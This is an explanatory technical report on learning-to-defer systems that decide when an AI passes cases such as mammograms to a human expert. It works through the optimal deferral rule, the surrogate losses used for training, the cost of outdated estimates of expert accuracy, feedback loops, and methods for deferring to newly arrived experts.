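# When the people behind an AI deferral system change after deployment

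## How a system learns when to pass a case to a person

A deferral system answers some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Fraud teams at payment companies and moderation teams at large online platforms work this way, with software handling most cases. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for deciding which cases go to the person. The decision depends on an estimate of how accurate the person is on each kind of case, based on the person's past answers. The estimate stays accurate only while whoever receives the cases performs like the person who gave those answers.

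In a radiology department, an AI might read each new scan, report some itself and pass the others to the radiologist on duty. A narrow version of this is already legal in Europe. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its software had won European certification to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Breast screening programmes there read each mammogram twice, although around 97% turn out normal. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist, and the main study behind the certificate tested AI supporting two human readers rather than AI reporting alone. No programme has to adopt the software, and the company expects none to switch straight away.

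### The best rule for passing a case on

Let x be a case as the system sees it, here a scan and its accompanying record, and let y be the correct answer, one of K possibilities. The expert, whose answer is m, is any person the system can pass a case to, even a first-year trainee. The classifier, h, predicts the answer to a case. The deferral rule, r, which many papers call the rejector, gives the case to the classifier when r(x) = 0 and to the expert when r(x) = 1. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides itself. If it passes on 30 scans in every 100, its coverage is 70%.

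The rest of this report mainly uses two probabilities: c(x), the chance that the classifier answers case x correctly, and q(x), the chance that the expert does. Both describe groups of cases that look the same to the system, so q(x) = 0.85 means that the radiologist is right about 85 of every 100 scans that look like x. The radiologist may know things that x leaves out, such as what the patient said that morning, so q(x) can exceed c(x) even for the best possible classifier based on x.

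Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then gave it the form from which much later work starts. They score the whole arrangement with a single quantity, the combined 0-1 loss:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over all cases. Only one of the two terms can count for each case, because r(x) is either 0 or 1. L is therefore the error rate of the department as a whole, with no separate score for the software or the radiologist.

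Since L is an average over cases, a rule that minimises the chance of error on each case also minimises L. The chance of error on case x is 1 − c(x) if the classifier handles it and 1 − q(x) if the expert does, so the best rule defers when q(x) ≥ c(x) and otherwise leaves the case with the AI. At a tie the choice makes no difference, and the convention is to defer. The best classifier picks the most probable answer given x, which makes c(x) the probability of that answer.

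If 70% of scans like the current one are normal, 20% show a benign lesion and 10% show cancer, the best classifier labels the scan "normal". It is wrong on 30 such scans in 100, so c(x) = 0.70. If the radiologist is wrong on 15, then q(x) = 0.85, and passing the scan on halves the expected error. For a clearer scan with c(x) = 0.96 and q(x) = 0.93, the AI should keep the case, even though the radiologist is very accurate on such scans.

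The 0-1 loss counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no hospital would accept. Mozannar and Sontag also formulate the problem for general losses, which can include a penalty for using the expert's time. With a penalty of 0.20 per case, the first scan above would stay with the AI, because 0.85 − 0.20 is less than 0.70. For a department with several people on call, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding rule, which is to find the person with the highest q(x) and compare that value with c(x).

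Dividing the work between people and an algorithm can reduce errors even when one side is better on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by high blood sugar. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and an algorithm 4%. Splitting the images between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small set, which could go to the doctors. Their scheme ranks images by expected human error minus expected algorithmic error (in the notation above, c(x) − q(x)) and gives the algorithm the top-ranked images. The 3.5% reflects extra attention as well as good sorting, because doctors who no longer had to grade the easy images could give the hard ones several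 independent readings.

### Why low confidence is not enough

In an older approach, the AI answers when its confidence is high and abstains when it is low, without regard to who takes the remaining cases. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 studied the trade-off between the error rate and the share of cases a machine rejects. In the standard version, every abstention carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.20, the AI should answer whenever its chance of error is below 0.20, that is, whenever c(x) is above 0.80.

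Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer and learning to abstain become the same problem if the person has the same expected loss on every case. When q(x) is constant, the best rule above, "defer if q(x) ≥ c(x)", becomes a fixed threshold on the AI's confidence. So abstaining on low confidence implicitly assumes that the person is equally good at every case.

Their example of where this goes wrong is a system for detecting melanoma that does badly on tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold sends those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, with q(x) = 0.50 against c(x) = 0.55, this raises the number of errors from 45 to 50 in 100 cases. The threshold can also keep cases that the doctor would handle better. On an illness the doctor knows well, with q(x) = 0.97 and c(x) = 0.90, a threshold of 0.80 leaves the case with the AI, which gets 7 fewer cases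 right in 100 than the doctor would.

Vara's product, as the company describes it, follows the older pattern, in which a mammogram skips the radiologist if the AI classifies it as clearly normal, regardless of who is on duty. Less of this rule can go out of date when the staff change, although whoever sets the threshold still needs some idea of how good the radiologists are. A rule that uses q(x) can do better, but q(x) then has to be kept accurate.

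### How training works, and why it needs the expert's answers

In practice nobody knows c(x) or q(x), so the system has to learn from records. Each record holds a case x, the correct answer y and the expert's answer m.

The error rate L is a poor thing to train on directly. A small adjustment to a neural network usually changes no decision at all, so L stays flat and offers no hint about which way to adjust. Engineers train on a surrogate loss instead, a smooth stand-in that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate gives the network K + 1 outputs, one for each possible answer and one more for "defer". The network turns its raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write p(k | x) for the share on answer k and p(defer | x) for the share on deferring. The loss on one record is then

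loss = − log p(y | x) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer | x)

The first term shrinks as the share given to the correct answer grows. The second shrinks as the "defer" share grows, but it appears only in records where the expert was right. Because the shares must add up to 1, a larger share for one output leaves less for the others, and records the expert got right shift some of the total to "defer". In use, the system acts on the largest output.

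Averaging the loss over many scans of the same kind shows why this recovers the best rule. In that average, the logarithm of each answer's output is weighted by the answer's probability, and the logarithm of the "defer" output is weighted by q(x). The weights add up to 1 + q(x). The average loss is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights, so the "defer" output settles at q(x) / (1 + q(x)) and the output for the most likely answer at c(x) / (1 + q(x)). Both have the same denominator, so the "defer" output is at least as large as every other output exactly when q(x) ≥ c(x). For the first scan above, the outputs would be 0.46 for "defer", 0.38 for "normal", 0.11 for "benign" and 0.05 for "cancer". Statisticians call a surrogate with this property consistent. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network.

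The expert enters this training only through the factor 1{m = y}. Without m there is no second term, and nothing trains the system to defer. The alternative is to train one network to answer the cases and another to predict when the expert will be right, and then compare the two, much as Raghu and colleagues did. This also needs the expert's answers, and it tends to need more data. Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, their single network reached 70.12% accuracy and the pair of networks 62.33%. Joint training also lets the classifier specialise in the cases that the expert handles badly.

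Expert answers are expensive, but the factor 1{m = y} records only whether the expert was right, so a model trained on some expert answers can estimate it for other cases. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which crowdworkers had labelled. They used half of those images to train a model of when the human errs, then used its predictions for the 50,000 training images that had no human label. On the remaining test images, the resulting system was right 96.29% of the time at a coverage of 51.67%, compared with about 95.2% for the human alone and 95.09% for the pair of networks. The gain is small, and the human was simulated by drawing at random from the crowd's recorded answers, so the test could not show the effect of a person tiring or leaving. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) object that this method fails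 if the cases with human answers differ from those without. In a working fraud team they will differ, because analysts see the cases on which the software is least confident.

The surrogate's guarantee covers only which output is largest, so a trained network may still give a useless estimate of q(x). In theory, dividing the "defer" share by the sum of the other shares recovers q(x), as 0.46 / 0.54 recovers the radiologist's 0.85. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed out that the result exceeds 1 whenever the "defer" share passes one half, and nothing in the network keeps the share below that. In their CIFAR-10 simulation, this happened on 39.4% of the test images. They replaced the competing shares with a separate yes-or-no output for each answer and for "the expert is right". The average gap between predicted and actual expert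 accuracy was 3.01% with their version, against 7.58% for the original after they capped its estimates at 1. Montreuil and colleagues keep competing shares for the K answers and give each expert an independent yes-or-no output. A department that wants to notice a radiologist slipping from 0.85 to 0.75 needs a reliable estimate of q(x), because the drop may not change the order of the outputs.

### What the recipe assumes about people

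Whichever surrogate the engineers choose, they learn q(x) from old answers and apply it to new cases. Madras and colleagues model the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and the later versions above keep the "fixed". Call any difference between q(x) in the training data and q(x) in use an expert change. After one, the deferral rule goes on comparing c(x) with the old figure, and some cases go to the wrong side. The recipe rules such changes out, and secures the records it needs, by assuming the following:

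1. The person who receives the cases is the person whose answers are in the training data, an assumption that Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, found in all earlier deferral systems.
2. That person's accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same from hour to hour and from year to year, or in the words of Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, it is "static and time-invariant".
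3. The person judges a case in the same way whether or not he or she knows that the AI passed it on.
4. The case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, positive and negative cases that a person sees, has no effect on how that person judges any one of them.
5. Every training case has a known outcome, including the cases that nobody followed up because of an earlier decision.

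## What it costs when the estimate of the person is out of date

Let q(x) be the expert's accuracy on case x in the training data, and q′(x) their accuracy on it in use. An expert change is any difference between the two, whatever its cause. Mou and colleagues formalize the purest form, in which only the expert's answers shift over time, while the cases and their correct answers follow the same pattern as before. Then c(x) does not change, and only the expert's side of the comparison needs updating.

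Some real changes in people fall outside this definition. Suppose that in every hundred scans of some kind, a radiologist now misses one fewer cancer but raises one more false alarm. Her q(x) stays the same, so her expected 0-1 loss does too. A hospital that gives missed cancers more weight than false alarms would have to track the two kinds of error separately.

Other things can change too, and from the department's overall error rate alone they are hard to tell from an expert change.

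| What changes | Example | c(x) | q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's answers | A stand-in takes over | Same | Changes |
| Which cases arrive | A new clinic sends more of the difficult scans | Same | Same |
| The relation between cases and answers | A new disease produces a familiar pattern on the scan | Changes | Usually changes |
| The AI model | The developer installs a new classifier | Changes | Same, unless the person sees the AI's output |

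If only the mix of arriving cases changes, the old rule is still right for each case, provided its estimates were already good for that kind of case. If the relation between cases and answers changes, q(x) usually changes along with c(x). This counts as an expert change even though the radiologist reads exactly as before, and engineers have to estimate both again.

Updating the AI model can also change the person's accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. In their experiment, online workers judged whether boxes were defective. They could accept an AI's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if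 it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the new version made errors on boxes that the old one had got right, the workers and AI together did worse than with no update. These workers saw advice on every case, unlike people in a deferral system. But if a deferral system shows its prediction when it passes a case on, q(x) is the accuracy of a person who has seen that prediction, so an update can change q(x).

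### The same doctor with harder scans

Suppose that a radiologist is as skilled as ever but now receives harder scans, and that a run of hard scans does not affect how she reads each one. Whether this is an expert change depends on whether x records how hard a scan is. If it does, q(x) is unchanged for every x. She makes more errors because she receives more of the kinds of scans on which she always made more errors, so the rule does not need to change.

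Now suppose the system works from a reduced image in which subtle scans look the same as plain ones. She is right on 95% of the plain scans and 75% of the subtle ones. When the two kinds were equally common, q(x) was 0.85. If subtle scans become 80% of the group, q′(x) is 0.79. This is an expert change by the definition, and the deferral rule needs the new figure, but a manager would be wrong to read it as a decline in her skill. The AI may also do worse on subtle scans, so c(x) needs checking too.

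Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) produced the same effect with census data in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a model on West Virginia records, leaving out education, to predict who had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the records and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

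The method compares old and new performance on a shared mix, S, made up of the kinds of case that are common in both periods. The same arithmetic works for a person's errors:

change in error rate = (E_S[1 − q] − E_old[1 − q]) + E_S[q − q′] + (E_new[1 − q′] − E_S[1 − q′])

E_old, E_new and E_S are averages over the old, new and shared mixes of cases. The two outer brackets measure the effect of the change in cases, and the middle term measures the change in the expert. The middle term cannot distinguish a weaker radiologist from hidden difficulty in the cases, for the reason just given.

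### The price of an outdated rule

With the expert's accuracy now at q′, the department's accuracy under any rule r is the average of (1 − r(x)) · c(x) + r(x) · q′(x). Let r be the old rule, which defers when q(x) ≥ c(x), and r* the best new one, which defers when q′(x) ≥ c(x). Subtracting the accuracy of the first from that of the second gives

E[ (r*(x) − r(x)) · (q′(x) − c(x)) ]

Where the two rules agree, the first factor is 0 and the case adds nothing. If the old rule keeps a case that should now go to the expert, the case adds q′(x) − c(x). If it defers a case that the AI should now keep, the case adds c(x) − q′(x). Neither can be negative, so

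avoidable loss = E[ |q′(x) − c(x)| · 1{the better party on x has switched} ]

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved a result of this form for cascades, in which one model passes some inputs to a second model that takes more compute. Its objective is a special case of Mozannar and Sontag's, as the paper notes, with the second model as the expert. Any penalty for using the expert is subtracted from both q(x) and q′(x).

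Better routing can recover this loss and no more. The department may also fall short of what it expected because the best available party on some cases is now less accurate than before:

unavoidable loss = E[ max(c(x), q(x)) ] − E[ max(c(x), q′(x)) ]

The two losses add up to the whole gap between expected and actual accuracy. The unavoidable part is negative if the expert has improved.

In an invented department, the radiologist's accuracy falls on all three kinds of scan:

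| Scans | Share | AI, c | Radiologist before, q | Radiologist now, q′ | Old rule | Best new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | AI | AI |
| Medium | 25% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 | Radiologist | AI |
| Hard | 15% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Radiologist | Radiologist |

The department expected to be right on 94.4% of scans (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.80). Under the old rule it is now right on 90.4%, and the best new rule would raise that to 91.15%. In 10,000 scans, the old rule now leads to 400 more errors than expected. The best new rule would prevent 75 of them, all on medium scans, where the better party has switched (0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075). The other 325 would remain under any rule unless the department had a better radiologist or a better classifier.

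On the medium scans, the radiologist's accuracy fell by ten points, from 0.92 to 0.82. Seven of those points are unavoidable because the best accuracy now available is the AI's 0.85, and the other three are avoidable. Whenever the more accurate party on a case switches, c(x) lies between q(x) and q′(x), so the avoidable loss on that case is never larger than the change in the expert's accuracy.

"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable with the present classifier. Leitão and colleagues warn that joint training makes a system brittle, because the classifier learns little about the cases likely to be deferred. If joint training had left the AI at 0.70 on medium scans, the radiologist at 0.82 would still be the better choice, so the old rule would be the best available and the department would stay at 90.4% until someone retrained the classifier.

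Some changes in an expert's performance don't affect the system's accuracy. If the radiologist's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.70 on easy scans only, the department's accuracy would stay at 94.4%, because the AI reads those scans anyway. The decline would matter only if the AI broke down and she had to take over.

Accuracy can improve and still fall short of what the department could have had. Suppose engineers install the best new rule, and the radiologist then returns to her old form. The AI keeps reading the medium scans with an accuracy of 0.85, although she would now reach 0.92. Overall accuracy rises from 91.15% to 92.65% because she does better on the hard scans, but it would have reached 94.4% if the medium scans had gone back to her. This avoidable loss of 1.75 points is more than twice the 0.75 points the department lost by noticing her decline late. It is also easier to overlook,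 because overall accuracy has gone up and she no longer gets the scans that would reveal her recovery.

In practice, the loss depends on how often q′(x) crosses c(x). Mou and colleagues ran simulations in which an expert's accuracy followed the curves of three real image annotators. A single rule fitted to the whole session scored 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points below rules that accounted for the changes. This gap is a rough estimate of the avoidable loss, because the classifier was also trained slightly differently.

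### Changes from outside and changes the rule causes

Leitão and colleagues divide changes in human behaviour into those with outside causes and those that respond to the system that assigns the cases. A change has an outside cause if q′(x) would have been the same under a different deferral rule, as when a radiologist falls ill or a locum covers a holiday. The rule itself can also change q(x), through how many cases it sends, which kinds, and what the person sees with them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on what the person sees, treating the expert's answer as dependent on how the system presents the AI's output.

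The same event can happen independently of the deferral rule or because of it. A radiologist may be tired because it is four in the afternoon or because the rule has sent her 90 difficult scans since lunch. The rule can even cause a resignation. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents an economic model in which a worker's future skill depends on how much of the work the firm routes through that worker, and mobile workers prefer employers whose jobs build more valuable skills.

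After an outside change, retraining once is enough in principle. Engineers collect answers from the new situation, estimate q′(x) and fit a new rule, which removes all the avoidable loss. Installing the new rule does not change q′(x), so the rule stays right until something else changes it. If the old rule caused the change, installing a new one can change q(x) again.

Suppose the radiologist gets 90% of medium scans right when she reads few of them, but the workload lowers this to 80% when she reads them all. The AI gets 85% right. If a rule sends her every medium scan, her recorded accuracy falls below the AI's, so the next rule sends her none. Her accuracy then returns to 90% on any she is asked to check, so the rule after that sends her all of them again, and the rule keeps alternating with each retraining.

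If her accuracy falls in a straight line as her share of the medium scans grows, sending her a random half of them would stop the swings. She and the AI would then both be right 85% of the time, so the new records would give no reason to change the split. But sending her a random quarter would raise overall accuracy on medium scans from 85% to about 85.6%, because she would get 87.5% of hers right.

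Performative prediction is the study of such loops. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces, and optimal if no other model would do better once in use. In the example, sending half the scans is stable and sending a quarter is optimal. Retraining is a way to find stable models. Finding an optimal one requires some knowledge of how people would respond to untried rules, which the current records generally lack. Gao and colleagues try to learn those responses from past interactions, which works only if those interactions cover enough of the alternatives.

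Retraining is certain to settle on a stable model when the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The standard theorem, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, uses three numbers: ε for how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β for how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ for how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that retraining is not guaranteed to settle without these assumptions. A neural network trained to make yes-or-no deferrals does not usually meet them, so a radiology department that uses one usually can't rely on the theorem.

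*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers stronger influence in a simpler model, where the next estimate equals a fixed part plus a feedback coefficient times the current estimate. Suppose a high estimate brings the radiologist more cases and therefore more practice, and her next measured accuracy is 0.40 + 0.5 × the current estimate. Starting from 0.90, the next estimates are 0.85 and 0.825, and they continue towards 0.80. With a coefficient above 1, the estimates would diverge. Hardt proves that shrinking every estimate by a large enough factor makes the sequence settle, however strong the positive feedback.

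Shrinking the estimates is a problem for deferral because it also changes the value they settle at. In this example, dividing each estimate by 1.5 would make them settle at 0.40 instead of 0.80, and the deferral rule has to compare that value with c(x). Hardt gives a correction, but it requires the feedback coefficient. Two successive retrainings are enough to calculate the coefficient if nothing else is changing, but not if the radiologist is also changing for outside reasons.

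Because skill depends on practice, a department can also get stuck in a bad arrangement. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who hands more tasks to an AI whenever the AI does better, and whose skill grows with practice and decays without it. If the share of tasks handed over is fixed, skill ends at the same level wherever it started, but if the share follows performance, the person ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything. With one choice of the model's parameters, a person who starts exactly as good as the AI loses all skill if they begin by handing over more than a third of the tasks, and becomes fully skilled if they hand over less. Engineers who keep refitting a deferral rule to current accuracy could cause the same loss of skill, even though each refit would be correct for the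 person at the time. The paper offers the model as a qualitative picture and does not fit it to real people.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) provides some evidence from people on where such loops end. In the study, 1,408 participants each solved ten knapsack problems, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, but sometimes submitted something worse, although comparing the two solutions was fairly easy. Extrapolating from these answers, the researchers estimated that a model repeatedly trained on people's assisted solutions would level off at about 92% of the maximum value. They could measure the 8% shortfall because a knapsack problem has a known best solution, whereas a hospital that uses its radiologists'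 readings as the correct answers has nothing to compare them with.

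## Deferring to people the system has never seen

When a locum covers the night shift or a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in for a month, the deferral rule uses somebody else's q(x). Engineers could collect a full set of answers from the newcomer and retrain the system, but she might leave before they finished. Tailor and colleagues instead treat the newcomer as a random draw from a population of possible experts. Radiologists who might work at the same hospital have had similar training and hold similar certificates, so the answers of those in the training data provide some information about those who are not.

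### One rule for a known expert, another for an unknown one

Write q_e(x) for the chance that expert e answers case x correctly. If q_e(x) is available for the person on duty, the best rule is the usual one with her own figure in it, which defers when q_e(x) ≥ c(x). If only the population is known, the best rule uses the average over everyone who might be on duty:

q̄(x) = E_e[ q_e(x) ], and the system defers when q̄(x) ≥ c(x)

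On case x, tailoring the rule to the person adds this much accuracy:

E_e[ max(c(x), q_e(x)) ] − max(c(x), q̄(x))

Tailoring deferral to the expert brings no gain unless possible experts fall on both sides of c(x), with some better than the AI on a case and others worse. If the AI is right on 60% of some kind of scan and every locum is right on between 75% and 95%, the system should defer those scans whichever locum is working, even though the locums differ a lot from each other.

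A simulation by Tailor and colleagues has that structure. The task has two possible answers and three clusters of points. In each of two clusters, all points share one answer, so a classifier gets them right. The third cluster is an even mix of both answers, and the classifier can do no better than chance on it. Three simulated experts are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time in every cluster. Their average is 58.7%, so the ideal average rule sends the mixed cluster to whichever expert is present and gets 58.7% of it right. The ideal tailored rule leaves the mixed cluster to the classifier when the first expert is present and sends it to either of the other two when they are. It gets 75% of the cluster right, the average of the classifier's 50% and the two experts' 80% and 95%.

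The trained systems behaved roughly as this arithmetic predicts. The one built on the average expert had a single boundary for everyone, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and, because it left part of the mixed cluster with the classifier, too little to the best. The tailored one, given 60 answers from the person on duty, never deferred to the 1% expert and passed the whole mixed cluster to the 95% expert. (With only two possible answers, someone who is wrong 99% of the time would be an excellent adviser if the system reversed her answers, but a deferral system takes the answer it gets.)

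### From a few dozen answers to a deferral rule

The tailored rule needs q_e(x) for a person with no record in the system. A department could describe her by years in practice, certificates and the quality of past diagnoses. But the relevant facts differ from job to job, so Tailor and colleagues mostly rely on a context set, a few cases with known correct answers that the newcomer also answers. They suggest that a radiologist could read some old scans as a warm-up before her shift.

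Fine-tuning is the simplest way to use those answers. Engineers first train a system for the average expert, replacing the factor 1{m = y} in the surrogate loss with the fraction of experts who got each case right. When the newcomer arrives, the software runs a few more training steps on her context set, between 1 and 20 in the experiments. If it runs too few, the system still treats her as an average expert, and if it runs too many, the system overfits to her 50 answers.

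The other approach uses a set encoder, a second network that turns each entry of the context set (the case, the correct answer and her answer) into a list of 128 numbers and averages the lists into one profile. The "defer" output depends on this profile and the scan. The outputs for the K answers depend on the scan alone, since her skill does not affect what the scan shows. Training uses many experts, each with a context set, and sums the loss over all of them, so the encoder learns which patterns in a few dozen answers predict success on other cases. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning. Different training cases can have answers from different experts, which suits the incomplete records of a real department.

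The encoder adapts to a newcomer without further training. In one timing test, a pass over 5,000 images took 14.6 seconds with the encoder and 248 seconds with fine-tuning, although each round of the original training took more than three times as long.

A plain average gives all 50 answers equal weight, so it can hide that a mediocre reader is excellent on one kind of scan. Tailor and colleagues added attention, which compares the current case with each entry in the context set and gives similar entries more weight. If the current picture shows a car, the expert's past answers on cars count most. To test this, they merged 100 kinds of object into 20 groups and simulated experts who were perfect on 12 of the 100 kinds, while the records showed only the group. With 100 answers per context set, attention beat plain averaging, and it beat fine-tuning by a wider margin.

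### Replacing five experts out of ten

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and images of traffic signs and skin lesions. Every expert was a computer program that always classified certain categories correctly (one of the ten in CIFAR-10, five of the 43 traffic signs, and one of the seven kinds of skin lesion). On the other categories, it was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. Tailor and colleagues trained the system on ten such experts, then replaced five of them with new ones and picked one of the resulting ten at random for each test image. The context sets held 50 answers, or 140 for skin lesions.

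The setting p controls how alike the experts are. At p = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 expert correctly labels all images in one category and about 19% of those in the others, including lucky guesses. The average accuracy q̄ across such specialists is only about 27%, so a rule designed for the average expert should leave nearly every image to the AI. A rule tailored to each specialist can instead send her the category she has mastered. At p = 0.95, every expert is right on at least 95% of the images in every category, so it hardly matters which expert is on duty.

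In line with this pattern, the tailored systems had their clearest lead when the experts varied most, and the lead narrowed as the experts became more alike. The lead was clearer with the encoder than with fine-tuning. When the researchers capped the share of cases that could go to the expert, the encoder kept its advantage on traffic signs and skin lesions only in the most varied population. Half of the test experts had also been in the training data, so the published accuracies average over familiar people and new ones.

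### Newcomers with unfamiliar strengths

The five replacements were generated in the same way as the people they replaced. But a first-year trainee, or a radiologist from a hospital with different habits, may have strengths and weaknesses that nobody in the training data had. Joshua Strong and colleagues addressed this problem in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), which uses Bayesian statistics to describe any expert in the same terms. They revised the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026).

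*Identity-Free Deferral* traces the weakness of the 2024 system to its encoder, which receives each category in a fixed position. If all the specialists in training were strong on categories 1 to 3, the network can learn a shortcut such as "defer when position 2 looks strong", and training does not prepare it for a newcomer who is strong on category 7. The best rule does not depend on how the categories are labelled. If someone swapped the names "benign" and "cancer" consistently throughout the data, the same scans should still go to the same people. The paper proves that its own design has this property and that standard encoders in general do not.

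*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, Papernotes' summary of the paper, describes how the system estimates a newcomer's accuracy in each category. The system counts how many context cases she answered and how many she got right, then combines the counts with a prior. If the prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely and she recognises 9 melanomas out of 10, her estimated accuracy is (9 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If she recognises 36 out of 40, the estimate is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

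If her accuracy depends only on the true category, these estimates determine q_e(x). The scan from the first section has a 70% chance of being normal, a 20% chance of showing a benign lesion and a 10% chance of showing cancer. A newcomer who is right on 95% of normal scans, 70% of benign ones and 60% of cancers has q_e(x) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.865, and the scan should go to her.

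The identity-free system uses less information than this. Its deferral network receives three numbers for each of two categories, the classifier's top answer and the category where the newcomer seems best. The three numbers are the classifier's confidence in that category, the newcomer's estimated accuracy on it, and the variance of that estimate. None of them identifies the category.

Training also requires fewer expert answers. Tailor's system needs the training experts' answers on the training cases, whereas this one gets all its information about people from their context sets. On a collection of blood-cell images, this system needed 120 answers per expert, while Tailor's needed 11,959. The loss replaces the right-or-wrong factor with the estimated accuracy minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, the melanoma reader above would get a value of 0.73 after 10 answers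 and 0.83 after 40, which makes the system less likely to defer to people when it has few of their answers.

Papernotes also guarantees that the system will identify a newcomer's best category if she answers enough cases. With seven categories, a 95% guarantee and a gap of 30 percentage points between her best category and the next, the formula requires about 125 answers per category. With a gap of 10 points, it requires more than 1,100. Such bounds tend to overestimate the number of answers needed, but a total of 120 across all categories is still well short of either requirement.

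When simulated experts' accuracy varied sharply between categories, the new design held up better than Tailor's system with new experts of an unfamiliar kind. On blood cells, its accuracy, averaged over different caps on deferral, fell from 81% with familiar kinds of expert to 80% with unfamiliar ones, while Tailor's system fell from 78% to 74%. On skin lesions, the new design fell from 80% to 77% and Tailor's system from 78% to 73%. When the simulated experts' accuracy was steadier, the methods were about equal.

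Strong and colleagues also used ImageNet-16H, in which real people labelled photographs with added visual noise. The benchmark site Wizwand lists the results on two pages, *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* for annotators like those in training and *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD* for annotators unlike them. The table compares the identity-free system with the better of two versions of Tailor's encoder.

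| Noise level | Identity-free, familiar kind | Tailor, familiar kind | Identity-free, unfamiliar kind | Tailor, unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 76% | 75% | 76% | 74% |
| 110 | 72% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| 125 | 64% | 62% | 66% | 63% |

The identity-free system is ahead by one to three points in every condition. But Tailor's system does about as well with unfamiliar people as with familiar ones, losing a point at two noise levels and gaining one at the third. So the evidence that unfamiliar newcomers seriously mislead it comes from simulated specialists, whose strengths may differ more sharply than those of real annotators. The version of Tailor's encoder that uses attention to adjust the profile to the current case did worse than the plain version in all six comparisons, although it did better in the test with simulated specialists.

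Describing a person by category misses differences within each category. A radiologist who finds obvious cancers but overlooks subtle ones gets a single figure for cancer. With enough answers, attention could in principle pick up the difference, but a few dozen noisy answers from a real person may be too few.

### Asking for fewer answers

Training on a whole population is expensive because many experts have to label many cases. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) generate most of those labels by machine in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. They pool the few answers the experts gave and train one network on them to predict whether a given expert will be right on a given image. For images nobody labelled, they take the network's prediction for a lightly altered copy. If it is at least 95% confident, they train the network to predict the same for a heavily distorted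 copy. The trained network then fills in an answer for every expert on every training image, and they train Tailor's system on the result.

The method ran with as few as 20 real answers per training expert. A newcomer still had to supply a context set of 50, so the method reduces the work only for the people who help to build the system. With 100 answers per expert on CIFAR-10, the system reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone, which was deliberately weak so that the experts could improve on it. A system built on the average expert reached 85.8%, so most of the improvement came simply from deferring to experts. On traffic signs, with 86 answers per expert, the system reached 92.9%, compared with 74.8% for the classifier alone and 90.2% for the system built on the average expert.

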